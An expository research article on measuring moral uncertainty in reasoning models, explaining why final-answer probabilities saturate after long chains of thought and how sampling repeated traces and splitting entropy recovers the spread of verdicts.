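# Measuring Moral Uncertainty in Reasoning Models After Long Chains of Thought

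## Moral uncertainty and how a reasoning model reaches a verdict

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or wrong that would remain even if one knew every relevant fact. People have it about abortion, eating meat, and how much they owe to strangers. They also bring such questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and researchers have been trying to measure how uncertain the models' answers are. The obvious measure is the probability a model gives to each possible answer. A model seems close to undecided when it gives "permissible" a probability of 0.55, but not when the probability is 0.99.

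The probability a model assigns to its answer is much harder to trust as a measure of moral uncertainty in a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write an extended chain of thought before it answers. By the end of that chain, the probability is often close to 1, even on questions over which thoughtful people disagree. The reasoning may have settled the question, or the probability may no longer reflect the model's uncertainty, which could instead lie elsewhere, for instance in which chain of thought the model happened to write.

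### From question to answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities from the text with that token added. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token.

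A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace. *AdaptThink* (2025), a paper about models that learn when to think, describes the usual layout as a long passage of exploration, reflection and self-checking, followed by a closing marker and then the solution. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared five models on moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off, found that trace length ranged from 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, points out that outsiders usually see only a generated summary of the trace from closed commercial models.

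Write x for the question, z for the trace and a for the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out the probability of getting a particular trace and a particular answer as a product:

P(z, a | x) = P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

The factor P(a | x, z) is the final-answer probability, the one that tends to end up near 0 or 1. P(z | x) is the probability of the trace, and it is itself a product with one factor per token, so chance enters at every word. If an early draw yields "however" where it might have yielded "therefore", every later probability depends on a different text. To find how likely an answer is given the question alone, one has to add up over every trace the model could have written:

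P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

There are far too many possible traces to compute this sum exactly, but one can estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting the answers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) criticise most work on interpreting reasoning models for studying only one chain of thought when the model defines a distribution over many. The sum is also a different quantity from the probability the model gives when it must answer immediately, without a trace, and the two need not be equal.

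### Divided credence

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a woman, Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows these facts but doesn't know whether she is obligated to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The book represents moral uncertainty like hers as credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, divided among rival moral theories or among narrower moral claims, such as that killing is equivalent to letting die.

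The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case of factual uncertainty taken from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. Jill may have no moral doubts and be unsure only about which drug is the cure. Most real dilemmas involve both moral and factual uncertainty, so a model's verdicts may vary only because it assumes different facts each time, such as how likely the harm is or whether a warning would prevent it. A test question has to specify the facts for a spread of verdicts to count as moral uncertainty.

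A verdict can also flip because of noise from random token sampling, the order of the two options or a trivial change of wording, with no moral consideration behind the change. It is unclear, too, whether a language model has anything that should be called credence. We can observe a distribution over its outputs, but we need an argument to infer moral uncertainty from it.

An agent's credences are hard to infer from its choices because the choices also depend on the rule it uses to reach a verdict. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that an act is permissible and 0.4 that it isn't, and always gives the likelier answer. If asked a hundred times, it will say "permissible" every time, even though it is uncertain. An agent that answered in proportion to the same credences would say "permissible" about sixty times in a hundred. Someone could infer its credence from that frequency, but only if they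 already knew which rule it followed.

MacAskill and colleagues call the rule of always picking the option most likely to be right My Favorite Option, and they reject it as a guide to action because it ignores how much is at stake. In one of their cases, an agent has credence 0.51 in a view on which act A is permissible and act B is slightly wrong, and credence 0.49 in a view on which B is permissible and A is gravely wrong. They think the agent should hedge and choose B, although B is more likely to be wrong. Whether or not they are right, the possibility of hedging makes it hard to infer a model's credences from its verdicts. A model that gives the cautious verdict every time might have a high credence in the cautious view, or it might have a credence below one half but treat the other mistake as worse, and its verdicts would be the same either way.

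The standard measure of spread is entropy. For a choice between two options, one with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits. An even split gives 1 bit, a split of 80 to 20 gives 0.72, and 99 to 1 gives 0.08. The curve is very flat in the middle: at 0.6 the entropy is still 0.97, so it barely separates a slight lean from no lean at all. The agent above has 0.97 bits of entropy in its credences and 0 bits in its verdicts.

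Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, used this formula on 32 open models and 9,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They started each model's answer with the word "Case" and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. This reading is almost as direct as possible, and it leaves no room for a reasoning trace before the answer.

### MoralChoice, a measurement from 2023

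The best-known attempt to measure this on moral questions predates the wide use of reasoning models. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave a survey called MoralChoice to 28 language models, ranging from one with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. Each scenario describes a situation and offers two actions. The survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, where one action is clearly better, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, where neither action is clearly better, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother in constant pain die when she asks her child to.

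The two labels rest on different evidence. For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 generated 1,142 candidates. The authors removed duplicates, had three paid annotators judge whether one action was clearly preferable, and dropped the scenarios the annotators found ambiguous. For the high-ambiguity set, the authors wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce 2,000 more in the same style, and kept 680 after removing duplicates and incoherent items. These scenarios are labeled ambiguous because they were designed to be, which is weaker evidence than annotators' judgments.

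Models answer in sentences, so Scherrer and colleagues had to convert text into choices. They defined the action likelihood as the total probability of all the texts that express a preference for a given action, and the action entropy as the entropy of that distribution over the two actions. Several of the companies did not disclose text probabilities, so the researchers sampled answers at temperature 1, sorted them into actions with a set of matching rules, and counted them. To guard against effects of wording, they put each scenario in six forms, using three question templates and two orders of the options. They drew ten answers per form for high-ambiguity scenarios (60 per scenario) and five per form for low-ambiguity ones. The marginal action entropy is the entropy computed after averaging the action likelihoods over the six forms.

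It follows from the definitions that the marginal action entropy is the sum of the average entropy within a single wording and a term for how far the answers shift from one wording to another. Three small OpenAI models had high marginal entropy even on the low-ambiguity scenarios. They were quite certain within any one wording, but gave different answers when the order of the options or the template changed. Anyone who looked only at the total would have mistaken this failure to follow the question for moral uncertainty.

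As one would hope, most models gave answers close to common sense on the easy scenarios and widely spread answers on the hard ones. But seven models, mostly large commercial ones and including GPT-4, had an average marginal action entropy of about 0.7 on the hard scenarios, roughly an 80/20 split, even though these were chosen because neither action was clearly right. GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to favour the same actions, and all four strongly favoured refusing to help the dying mother. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preference data caused these shared preferences, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Some models were already giving confident verdicts on contested dilemmas before long chains of thought were in use.

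Part of the procedure would inflate measured uncertainty. When a model gave no valid answer to a particular wording of a scenario, the authors entered a likelihood of 0.5, which counts a refusal or a garbled reply as an even split. They report that only a small set of scenarios drew refusals, and an added instruction was enough to get answers to those.

The scenarios have stayed in use longer than the models first tested on them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses all 1,367 to score how often two models choose the same action. The sampling design is harder to apply to reasoning models. It requires 60 answers to each of 680 dilemmas, or 40,800 per model, which is a modest number when each answer is a sentence long. A reasoning model must generate a complete trace for every sample, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this added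 computation as a central constraint.

### An invented case without an answer key

The following running example, including its numbers, is invented. Someone asks a model whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to prevent a moderate harm to a third person, and specifies that the harm will happen if the doctor keeps silent and won't if she speaks. When the model answers without reasoning, it gives "permissible" a probability of 0.58. The same model then answers the question 20 times with reasoning. Thirteen of the traces end in "permissible" and seven in "impermissible", and at the end of every trace the model gives its verdict a probability of 0.99.

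The same model and question therefore give three entropies. The answer without reasoning has an entropy of 0.98 bits. The 13 to 7 split, a share of 0.65, has an entropy of 0.93 bits. With only 20 traces, the standard error on that share is about 0.11, too large to distinguish it from 0.58. The probability at the end of any single trace has an entropy of 0.08 bits. A user who asks once sees only one trace and its verdict, and can't know what the other 19 concluded.

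For arithmetic problems, the standard way to decide which figure to believe is to test calibration, by collecting many questions with known answers and checking whether the model is right about 99 per cent of the time when it gives 0.99. The same test can be used on people. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which subjects who claimed to be 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. But the test needs an answer key, and there isn't one for contested dilemmas, the moral questions on which informed people disagree or rival ethical theories imply different verdicts. Even philosophers who believe that there are moral truths have no agreed list of them to mark the model against.

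For each of 30 dilemmas in *MOREBENCH*, one group of experts in moral philosophy wrote high-quality reasoning towards a conclusion that the researchers had assigned at random, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. Under scoring criteria that other experts had drawn up, the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. This shows that one can argue well for either conclusion, so one can't tell from the quality of a trace which verdict to count as right. It doesn't show that both conclusions are equally correct, and the researchers wanted criteria that would favour neither side.

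According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models rewards a correct final answer regardless of whether the trace was valid. That is reasonable in mathematics, but the doctor's question has no correct answer to reward. Any habits the model has for settling on a conclusion to that question may well come from training on different kinds of problems.

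One way to check a measure of uncertainty indirectly is to test whether it is higher on dilemmas labeled ambiguous than on others. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) did this with a system for weighing values, rights and duties, and found that the entropy of the system's output predicted which MoralChoice scenarios were high-ambiguity, although it had not been trained to do so. Such labels are too coarse to show whether 0.6 or 0.9 is the right level of confidence on a given dilemma. One can also compare the spread of the model's answers with disagreement among people, or with their hesitation, which *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) treats as a possible sign of unresolved moral conflict rather than noise.

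We can also check whether the verdict is stable. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024) tested consistency, using paraphrases of 10,000 queries, because moral questions have no correct answer. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a similar standard for people. If someone claims 99 per cent confidence in utilitarianism and a year later has switched to egalitarianism, the 99 per cent was probably too high. The model in the example does badly by that standard, since it gives one verdict with 0.99 confidence in thirteen traces and the opposite verdict with the same confidence in seven. But the test only catches overconfidence that shows up as a change of verdict. An agent with a credence of only 0.51 in a view will pass if it always reports the view it considers likelier.

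## Why the final answer looks almost certain after long reasoning

Suppose that in the last lines of one "permissible" trace in the doctor example, the model reasons that the harm is avoidable and the patient's claim to secrecy is real but weaker, so on balance the doctor may speak. After the marker that closes the reasoning, the model computes the probability of "permissible" from all the text so far. It gives 0.99 because that text already contains the conclusion. Even a careful reader who thinks the doctor should keep quiet could predict the verdict from the trace.

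A probability of 0.99 may be perfectly accurate as a forecast of the next word. If we gave the model the same finished trace a hundred times, it would answer "permissible" about 99 times. But the 0.99 only measures how well the answer agrees with the trace, not how close the trace came to ending the other way. If the model had sampled "and should prevail" instead of "but weaker" partway through, that could have reversed the verdict.

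Saturation is when the final-answer probability moves to nearly 0 or 1 by the end of a trace. This will happen if the trace reaches a conclusion and the model tends to stay consistent with the text so far, even if the model has no conviction about ethics.

The model's uncertainty summed over every token of the trace would mostly reflect wording, so it would be a poor measure of the lost doubt. If a trace has 1,000 tokens and the model has 0.3 bits of entropy at each, the total is 300 bits, but a choice between two verdicts can account for at most 1 of them. The rest comes from choices such as whether to write "however" or "but" and which example to mention first. To recover the doubt, we need to isolate the variation between traces that affects the verdict.

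### Splitting the entropy

By the sum given earlier, P(a | x) is the average of the final-answer probability P(a | x, z) over all the traces the model could write. The total entropy of the answer is

H(a | x) = −Σ_a P(a | x) log₂ P(a | x)

Replace the first P(a | x) with the average over traces, and write the one inside the logarithm as P(a | x, z) divided by the ratio P(a | x, z) / P(a | x). The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so the total separates into two sums:

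H(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × [−Σ_a P(a | x, z) log₂ P(a | x, z)] + Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_a P(a | x, z) log₂ [P(a | x, z) / P(a | x)]

The first sum is the within-trace uncertainty, which is the entropy of the answer given a fixed trace, averaged over traces. The second is the between-trace uncertainty, which arises because different traces lead to different verdicts. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every trace leaves the model with the same answer probabilities. This second sum is the mutual information between trace and answer, the average number of bits that someone who knows only the question would learn about the verdict by reading the trace.

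In the doctor example, thirteen traces end with a probability of 0.99 for "permissible" and seven with 0.01. The average is

(13 × 0.99 + 7 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.647

and the entropy at 0.647 is 0.94 bits. Every single trace has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the within-trace uncertainty is also 0.08. That leaves 0.86 bits between traces. The final-answer probability therefore shows under a tenth of the spread. Counting the verdicts and ignoring the probabilities gave 0.93 bits, so very little is lost by counting once the probabilities have saturated.

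A different model might end all 20 traces undecided, each giving "permissible" a probability of 0.647. Its total entropy would be the same 0.94 bits, but all of it would be within the traces, so a user could see it by checking the final-answer probability once. Whether that probability is useful depends on whether saturation happens, which we can't determine from the algebra.

Another easy mistake is to average the model's confidence in whichever verdict it gives, which hides disagreement between traces. In the doctor example, that confidence is 0.99 in every trace, so the average over 20 traces is also 0.99. The disagreement appears only when one averages the probability of the same option, "permissible", across all the traces. The next section discusses how many traces this takes.

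### Evidence from questions about images

In the most detailed study of this effect, *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. They ran four models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of one of the four that its developers had trained to reason. The questions came from four existing sets: general-knowledge questions about photographs (OK-VQA), visual mathematics (MathVista), expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet). The pet breeds were a control, since reasoning helps little in recognising a breed.

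The main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, tests whether a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It tracks how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B with two confidence scores. "Answer probability" is the probability of the answer's tokens, computed after the trace when there is one. "Agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common answer.

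| Questions | Confidence score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Answer probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| General knowledge | Answer probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| General knowledge | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Expert exam | Answer probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
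| Expert exam | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Visual mathematics | Answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Visual mathematics | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

In visual mathematics, accuracy rose from 63.6 per cent without reasoning to 70.4 per cent with the prompt and 80.3 per cent for the trained model. Over the same three conditions, the answer probability went from predicting errors fairly well to not predicting them at all. The decline was less uniform on other tasks. The trained model kept most of the ranking quality on the expert questions, while agreement lost at least half of its value on pet breeds, so reasoning can weaken agreement too.

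Another of Welch and colleagues' scores fits the decomposition closely. It also uses ten sampled answers, but it averages the log-probability of each answer after its own trace. With reasoning, this average estimates the within-trace uncertainty. The score never compares the answers with each other, so it can be low even when they differ, as Welch and colleagues point out. On visual mathematics, its ranking score fell from 0.440 without reasoning to 0.036 for the trained model, while agreement rose.

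Their proposed explanation is implicit answer conditioning, in which the trace settles on a conclusion before the model states its answer. This makes the answer's tokens easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is true. In one of their examples, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning. Its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the trace converges on it and ends higher than it was without reasoning. They also tracked the probability of the eventual answer through many traces on visual mathematics, and it rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

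Confidence rose with the number of times the final answer appeared in the trace, even among wrong answers. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since a question the model finds easy could lead it both to repeat an answer and to be confident in it. The length of the trace doesn't seem to cause the high confidence, because confidence tended to be lower after longer traces.

The masking experiment is better evidence. For 3,900 general-knowledge questions, Welch and colleagues replaced every mention of the predicted answer in the trace with a blank marker and recomputed that answer's probability. The ranking score of the answer probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So on these questions, reasoning lowered the score mostly because the model could copy the answer from the trace.

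The same treatment helped much less on visual mathematics, raising the score from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. Random masking pushed the score below zero. One plausible reason for the small gain is that the surrounding calculation reveals the answer even when the number is blanked out. My guess is that moral traces are more like this, since a passage can argue for a verdict at length without using the word "permissible".

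Welch and colleagues also ran what they call a toy experiment on 200 visual mathematics questions. They had the model reason and answer, then asked it to do so again in the same conversation, with its earlier output still in view. The log-probability of the first answer was clearly below zero, but from the second round on, the log-probability of its answers rose sharply towards zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1. According to the researchers, the model was becoming more likely to repeat itself, not more accurate. A single long trace containing several provisional answers may have a similar but weaker effect.

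### Right and wrong answers end up equally confident

In an appendix to *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in text-only reasoning models. They cut traces on competition mathematics problems at several points, added a sentence stating that the model had thought long enough, sampled eight answers from each cut, and computed the entropy of those answers. For both models they plotted, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 8B, the entropy fell along the trace and was low at the end, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

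Since all eight answers follow the same text, sampling them measures within-trace uncertainty without using token probabilities. The measurement is coarse. If the leading answer had a probability of 0.9, eight draws would still be unanimous 43 per cent of the time, so the test can't distinguish 0.9 from 0.999. It does rule out saturation being a quirk of reading probabilities directly.

Results were somewhat different for an earlier style of reasoning, in which a model writes a few short steps before its answer. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) elicited this style from six Llama and Gemma models by including four worked examples in each prompt. These prompts lowered the entropy of the answer tokens a good deal, but correct answers still had lower entropy than incorrect ones.

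The two results are compatible. An answer probability can be high for right and wrong answers alike and still be slightly higher when the model is right, so a difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 carries some information. Most of the answer-probability scores in the table are low but above zero, which also suggests this. The final-answer probability can therefore still be informative after reasoning, but a value of 0.99 can't be read as a 99% chance that the answer is right.

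### What the moral studies measure

All of these results come from questions with a right answer. Most studies that read answer probabilities on moral dilemmas used little or no reasoning before the answer, so they don't measure those probabilities after long reasoning.

Kwon and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" in cases about a self-driving car, also split entropy into a total, a conditional part and mutual information. The formulas look identical to the ones above, but their average runs over scenarios. Their conditional entropy is the model's average doubt about a single scenario, and their mutual information is how much its answer depends on which scenario it gets. Imagine a model that is certain of "1" in half of the scenarios and certain of "2" in the other half. It has a total entropy of 1 bit and a mutual information of 1 bit, and it has no doubt about anything.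 With traces in place of scenarios, a mutual information of 1 bit would mean that the model is evenly split on one and the same question. (The entropies that Scherrer and colleagues computed for MoralChoice allow a third version, in which the average runs over wordings.)

In the paper's main experiment, Kwon and colleagues switched on dropout, which randomly disables some of a model's attention weights, while the models were answering. Total entropy and mutual information rose, and conditional entropy hardly changed. Most models also moved closer to human preferences from a large earlier survey. At the higher dropout rate, for instance, the distance for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.703 to 0.550. Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence. But if conditional entropy hardly changed, the models were on average about as sure of each individual case as before. The change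 was in how their answers varied from case to case. The closer match may well be real, but I don't think the entropy decomposition supports that explanation.

In the same study, confidence varied more from one model to another than from one moral dimension to another. Most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models were much less so, almost regardless of the dilemma. People in the earlier survey strongly preferred to save more lives and were much less settled on whether the car should swerve or stay on course, while most of the models were about equally confident on both. None of the models had written a reasoning trace, so we shouldn't attribute all the certainty found after reasoning to the reasoning itself.

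Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 dilemmas and asked for a rating from 1 to 7 between two options. For seven of the models, they read the probabilities of the seven digits at the point where the answer appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't expose probabilities, so they drew 20 answers per dilemma. Before any attempt to influence the models, the average probability of a model's most probable rating ranged from about 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to almost 1.00 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

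Despite this near-certainty, the answers often changed when the dilemmas were reworded. Wang and Koch had another model reword a random sample of the dilemmas twice, keeping the options and the scale unchanged. Qwen-3.7-Max kept the same most probable position across all three wordings in only 60 per cent of 15 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average probability of 0.98, did so in 63 per cent of 16. The sample is small, and a change from 6 to 7 on the scale is less serious than a change of sides. Still, this is direct evidence that a model can give a probability near 1 to an answer to a moral question that changes when the question is reworded.

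Wang and Koch's main experiments are about social influence, but they also bear on implicit answer conditioning, because they put a conclusion into the text before the model answers. In one experiment, they told the model in the prompt that its previous answer had been a position it did not in fact favour. GPT-4o then gave that position a higher probability than its original favourite 90 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 80 per cent of the time, and Qwen-2.5 did so every time. For the other five models, most of them newer, the figure was between 12 and 42 per cent. Stating a conclusion can clearly shift a model's moral verdict towards it, but a bare statement often fails to do this in newer models.

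Adding an argument did not bring the answer probability close to 1 either. When the prompt contained a persuasive case for a position on the other side of the scale and a reminder of the model's earlier answer, the probability of that exact position rose by an average of 0.03 to 0.18, depending on the model. The original answer became less probable, but the probability did not concentrate on the new one. A model's own finished trace differs from these arguments because it is usually much longer and the model wrote it on the way to its answer. Still, these results are evidence against the view that any argument in the context will drive the answer probability to 1.

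The claim that moral verdicts look almost certain after long reasoning is therefore an inference from results on mathematics and image questions. I think this inference is fairly safe for traces that reach a clear conclusion. The effect appeared as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so it doesn't depend on the model being correct, and the lack of an agreed answer to a contested dilemma shouldn't matter. The inference is weaker for traces that never reach a conclusion. A model might set out both sides, note that reasonable people disagree, and then pick an option only because the answer format requires it. Its final-answer probability could then stay near 0.6, and the within-trace part of the entropy would be large.

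This is easy to check with an open model. A researcher could generate a few dozen traces for each of several hundred contested dilemmas, read the probability of both options at the end of each trace, and split the entropy into its within-trace and between-trace parts. If the within-trace part is near a tenth of the total, as in the doctor example, the inference would hold for that model. It would also be worth sorting the traces by whether they state a conclusion. If implicit answer conditioning is the explanation, the probabilities should saturate much less in traces that don't state one.

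## Measuring disagreement between repeated reasoning traces

If most of a model's uncertainty about a dilemma lies between its traces, a single trace can't show it. Measuring it requires asking the same question N times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and letting every trace finish. The share of traces ending in each verdict estimates P(a | x), and the entropy of those shares estimates the total uncertainty. Once the final-answer probabilities have saturated near 0 or 1, nearly all of that uncertainty lies between traces.

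Engineers already sample several reasoning traces for each mathematics problem and keep only the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, found that Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, solved 84.5 per cent of 500 problems with one trace each and 93.2 per cent when they took the most common of 32 answers. Someone who wants the right answer can discard the minority answers, but on a contested dilemma we want to know how large the minority is.

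Measuring disagreement also requires turning each reply into a verdict. Asking for a single word makes this easy, but the required word can bias the answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify them. Of 23,035 replies to moral dilemmas, 97.5 per cent contained a clear decision, and classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies they both scored.

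Refusals make disagreement between traces harder to measure. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a hundred times whether to push one person off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five (the footbridge dilemma). Of the replies, 43 were "yes" and 30 were refusals, so "yes" made up 43 per cent of all replies but 61 per cent of the 70 that weren't refusals. A refusal may come from safety training rather than moral doubt, so it is best to report refusals separately, alongside the entropy of the verdicts.

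### Averaging probabilities instead of counting verdicts

Counting loses information when a trace ends without a firm conclusion. If a trace leaves the model at 0.6 for "permissible", a count records only one random draw from that probability. With access to the probabilities, one can average them over the N traces instead:

P(a | x) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ P(a | x, zᵢ)

Arzhantsev and colleagues start from the exact version of this sum, over all possible traces, and treat vote counting as a coarse way of estimating it. They don't compare the noise in the two estimates, but it is easy to work out. Write q for the probability of "permissible" after a given trace, and p for the average of q over traces. A count of N verdicts has variance p(1 − p)/N, while an average of N probabilities has variance Var(q)/N. The two are related by

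p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

where E is the average over traces. The last term can't be negative, so averaging is never noisier than counting. It removes the randomness of drawing an answer after the trace is finished.

Averaging can be much more precise than counting. Suppose half the traces end at 0.8 and the other half at 0.5. Then p is 0.65, Var(q) is 0.0225 and p(1 − p) is 0.2275, so averaging 20 traces is as precise as counting about 200. In the doctor example, however, q is always 0.99 or 0.01, so averaging cuts the variance by only 4 per cent and the standard error from 0.107 to 0.105. If q were exactly 0 or 1 every time, the two methods would give identical results. Counting is therefore good enough for saturated traces, which is useful because probabilities aren't available for some commercial models.

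Arzhantsev and colleagues also propose raising the averaged probabilities to a power and rescaling them, which increases the probability of the best-supported answer. This improved the performance of small Qwen3 models on mathematics and code. It would invalidate a measurement of moral uncertainty, however, because the fourth power turns a 65/35 split into 92/8.

### How many traces are enough

With 13 of 20 traces ending in "permissible", the observed share p̂ is 0.65. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true share, the Wilson interval, is

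[p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96. It runs from about 0.43 to 0.82. The model might be evenly split, or it might favour "permissible" by four to one, and its entropy could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1 bit. With 65 of 100 traces the interval shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.74, which at least rules out an even split. Even unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because 20 out of 20 still allows a true share as low as 0.84.

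The interval assumes that all the traces come from one fixed distribution, but hosted models can break this assumption. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same trolley prompt in two sessions nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 per cent, although the model version was the same and the answers were stable within each session. Himmelreich suggests that a change in the software around the model may explain the drop. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, but such a change could affect any hosted system.

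Small samples also make a model look more decided than it is. The chance that all N traces agree is pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. The table gives that chance and the average measured entropy for a model that splits 65/35 and one that splits 90/10.

| Traces | 65/35 model looks unanimous | 90/10 model looks unanimous | Average measured entropy, 65/35 (true value 0.93 bits) | Average measured entropy, 90/10 (true value 0.47 bits) |
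|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 73% | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1% | 35% | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 12% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.46 |

The measured entropy is too low on average because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere. If a model is split exactly evenly between two verdicts, its true entropy is 1 bit. Any uneven sample gives less than 1 bit and no sample can give more, so the errors can't cancel out. At other splits the errors partly cancel, but the average is still too low. For K possible verdicts and N traces, the average shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, or 0.04 bits for two verdicts and 20 traces. The approximation is poor for very small N.

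Testing more dilemmas doesn't remove this bias. Three traces on each of 680 dilemmas would give a precise average entropy, but it would be a third too low for a model that splits 65/35 on every dilemma. Researchers can add the expected shortfall back, or replace entropy with the share of trace pairs that disagree. In the doctor example, 13 × 7 = 91 of the 190 pairs disagree, a rate of 0.48. An even split would give 0.5 in the long run. On average this rate equals 2p(1 − p) exactly, even with only two traces per dilemma, so it is a better choice for a large survey with few traces per question.

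Small samples matter because reasoning traces use many tokens. An earlier study recorded 2,639 reasoning tokens per call for Qwen3.5. At that rate, 20 traces on each of MoralChoice's 680 high-ambiguity dilemmas would use about 36 million tokens. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many traces.

Extra traces are most useful where the vote is close. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) collected 16 answers to each of 1,000 non-moral reasoning questions, and the vote was unanimous on 457. On the 201 questions where the top two answers were within six votes of each other, collecting another 16 answers changed the most common answer in 33 cases. A researcher could start with ten traces per dilemma and add more only where they disagree. But about a third of the dilemmas on which a model splits 90/10 would look unanimous after ten traces and get no more.

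### Everyday dilemmas and older models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, applied repeated sampling to posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each of 200 posts, they drew 15 answers each from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B at temperature 0.4. The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post doesn't allow a verdict. They divided the entropy of the repeated verdicts by its maximum, log 5, so that 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over all five.

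The mean was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. These values are low. One dissenting verdict among 15 gives 0.152, so DeepSeek's mean was equivalent to about one dissent on every dilemma, and GPT-4.1's to one on every third or fourth. Small-sample bias makes all these figures somewhat too low.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then checked whether dilemmas with more spread in their verdicts across runs were also the ones where the verdict flipped after they edited the text. Some edits changed a trivial detail, others changed who narrates, and others added a remark, such as that everyone sided with the narrator. They computed the entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so that no answer was used in both measures. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The abstract gives a higher range,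 0.37 to 0.71, but the split-sample figures are safer. At those correlations, entropy accounts for between about a twentieth and about a quarter of the variation in flip rates, so repeated sampling only partly identifies which verdicts are fragile.

Repeating the same prompt can make a model's verdicts look settled even when they would change if the prompt were arranged differently. In a separate test with three runs per dilemma, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1 per cent of dilemmas. But its verdict changed on 39 of 100 dilemmas when the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions.

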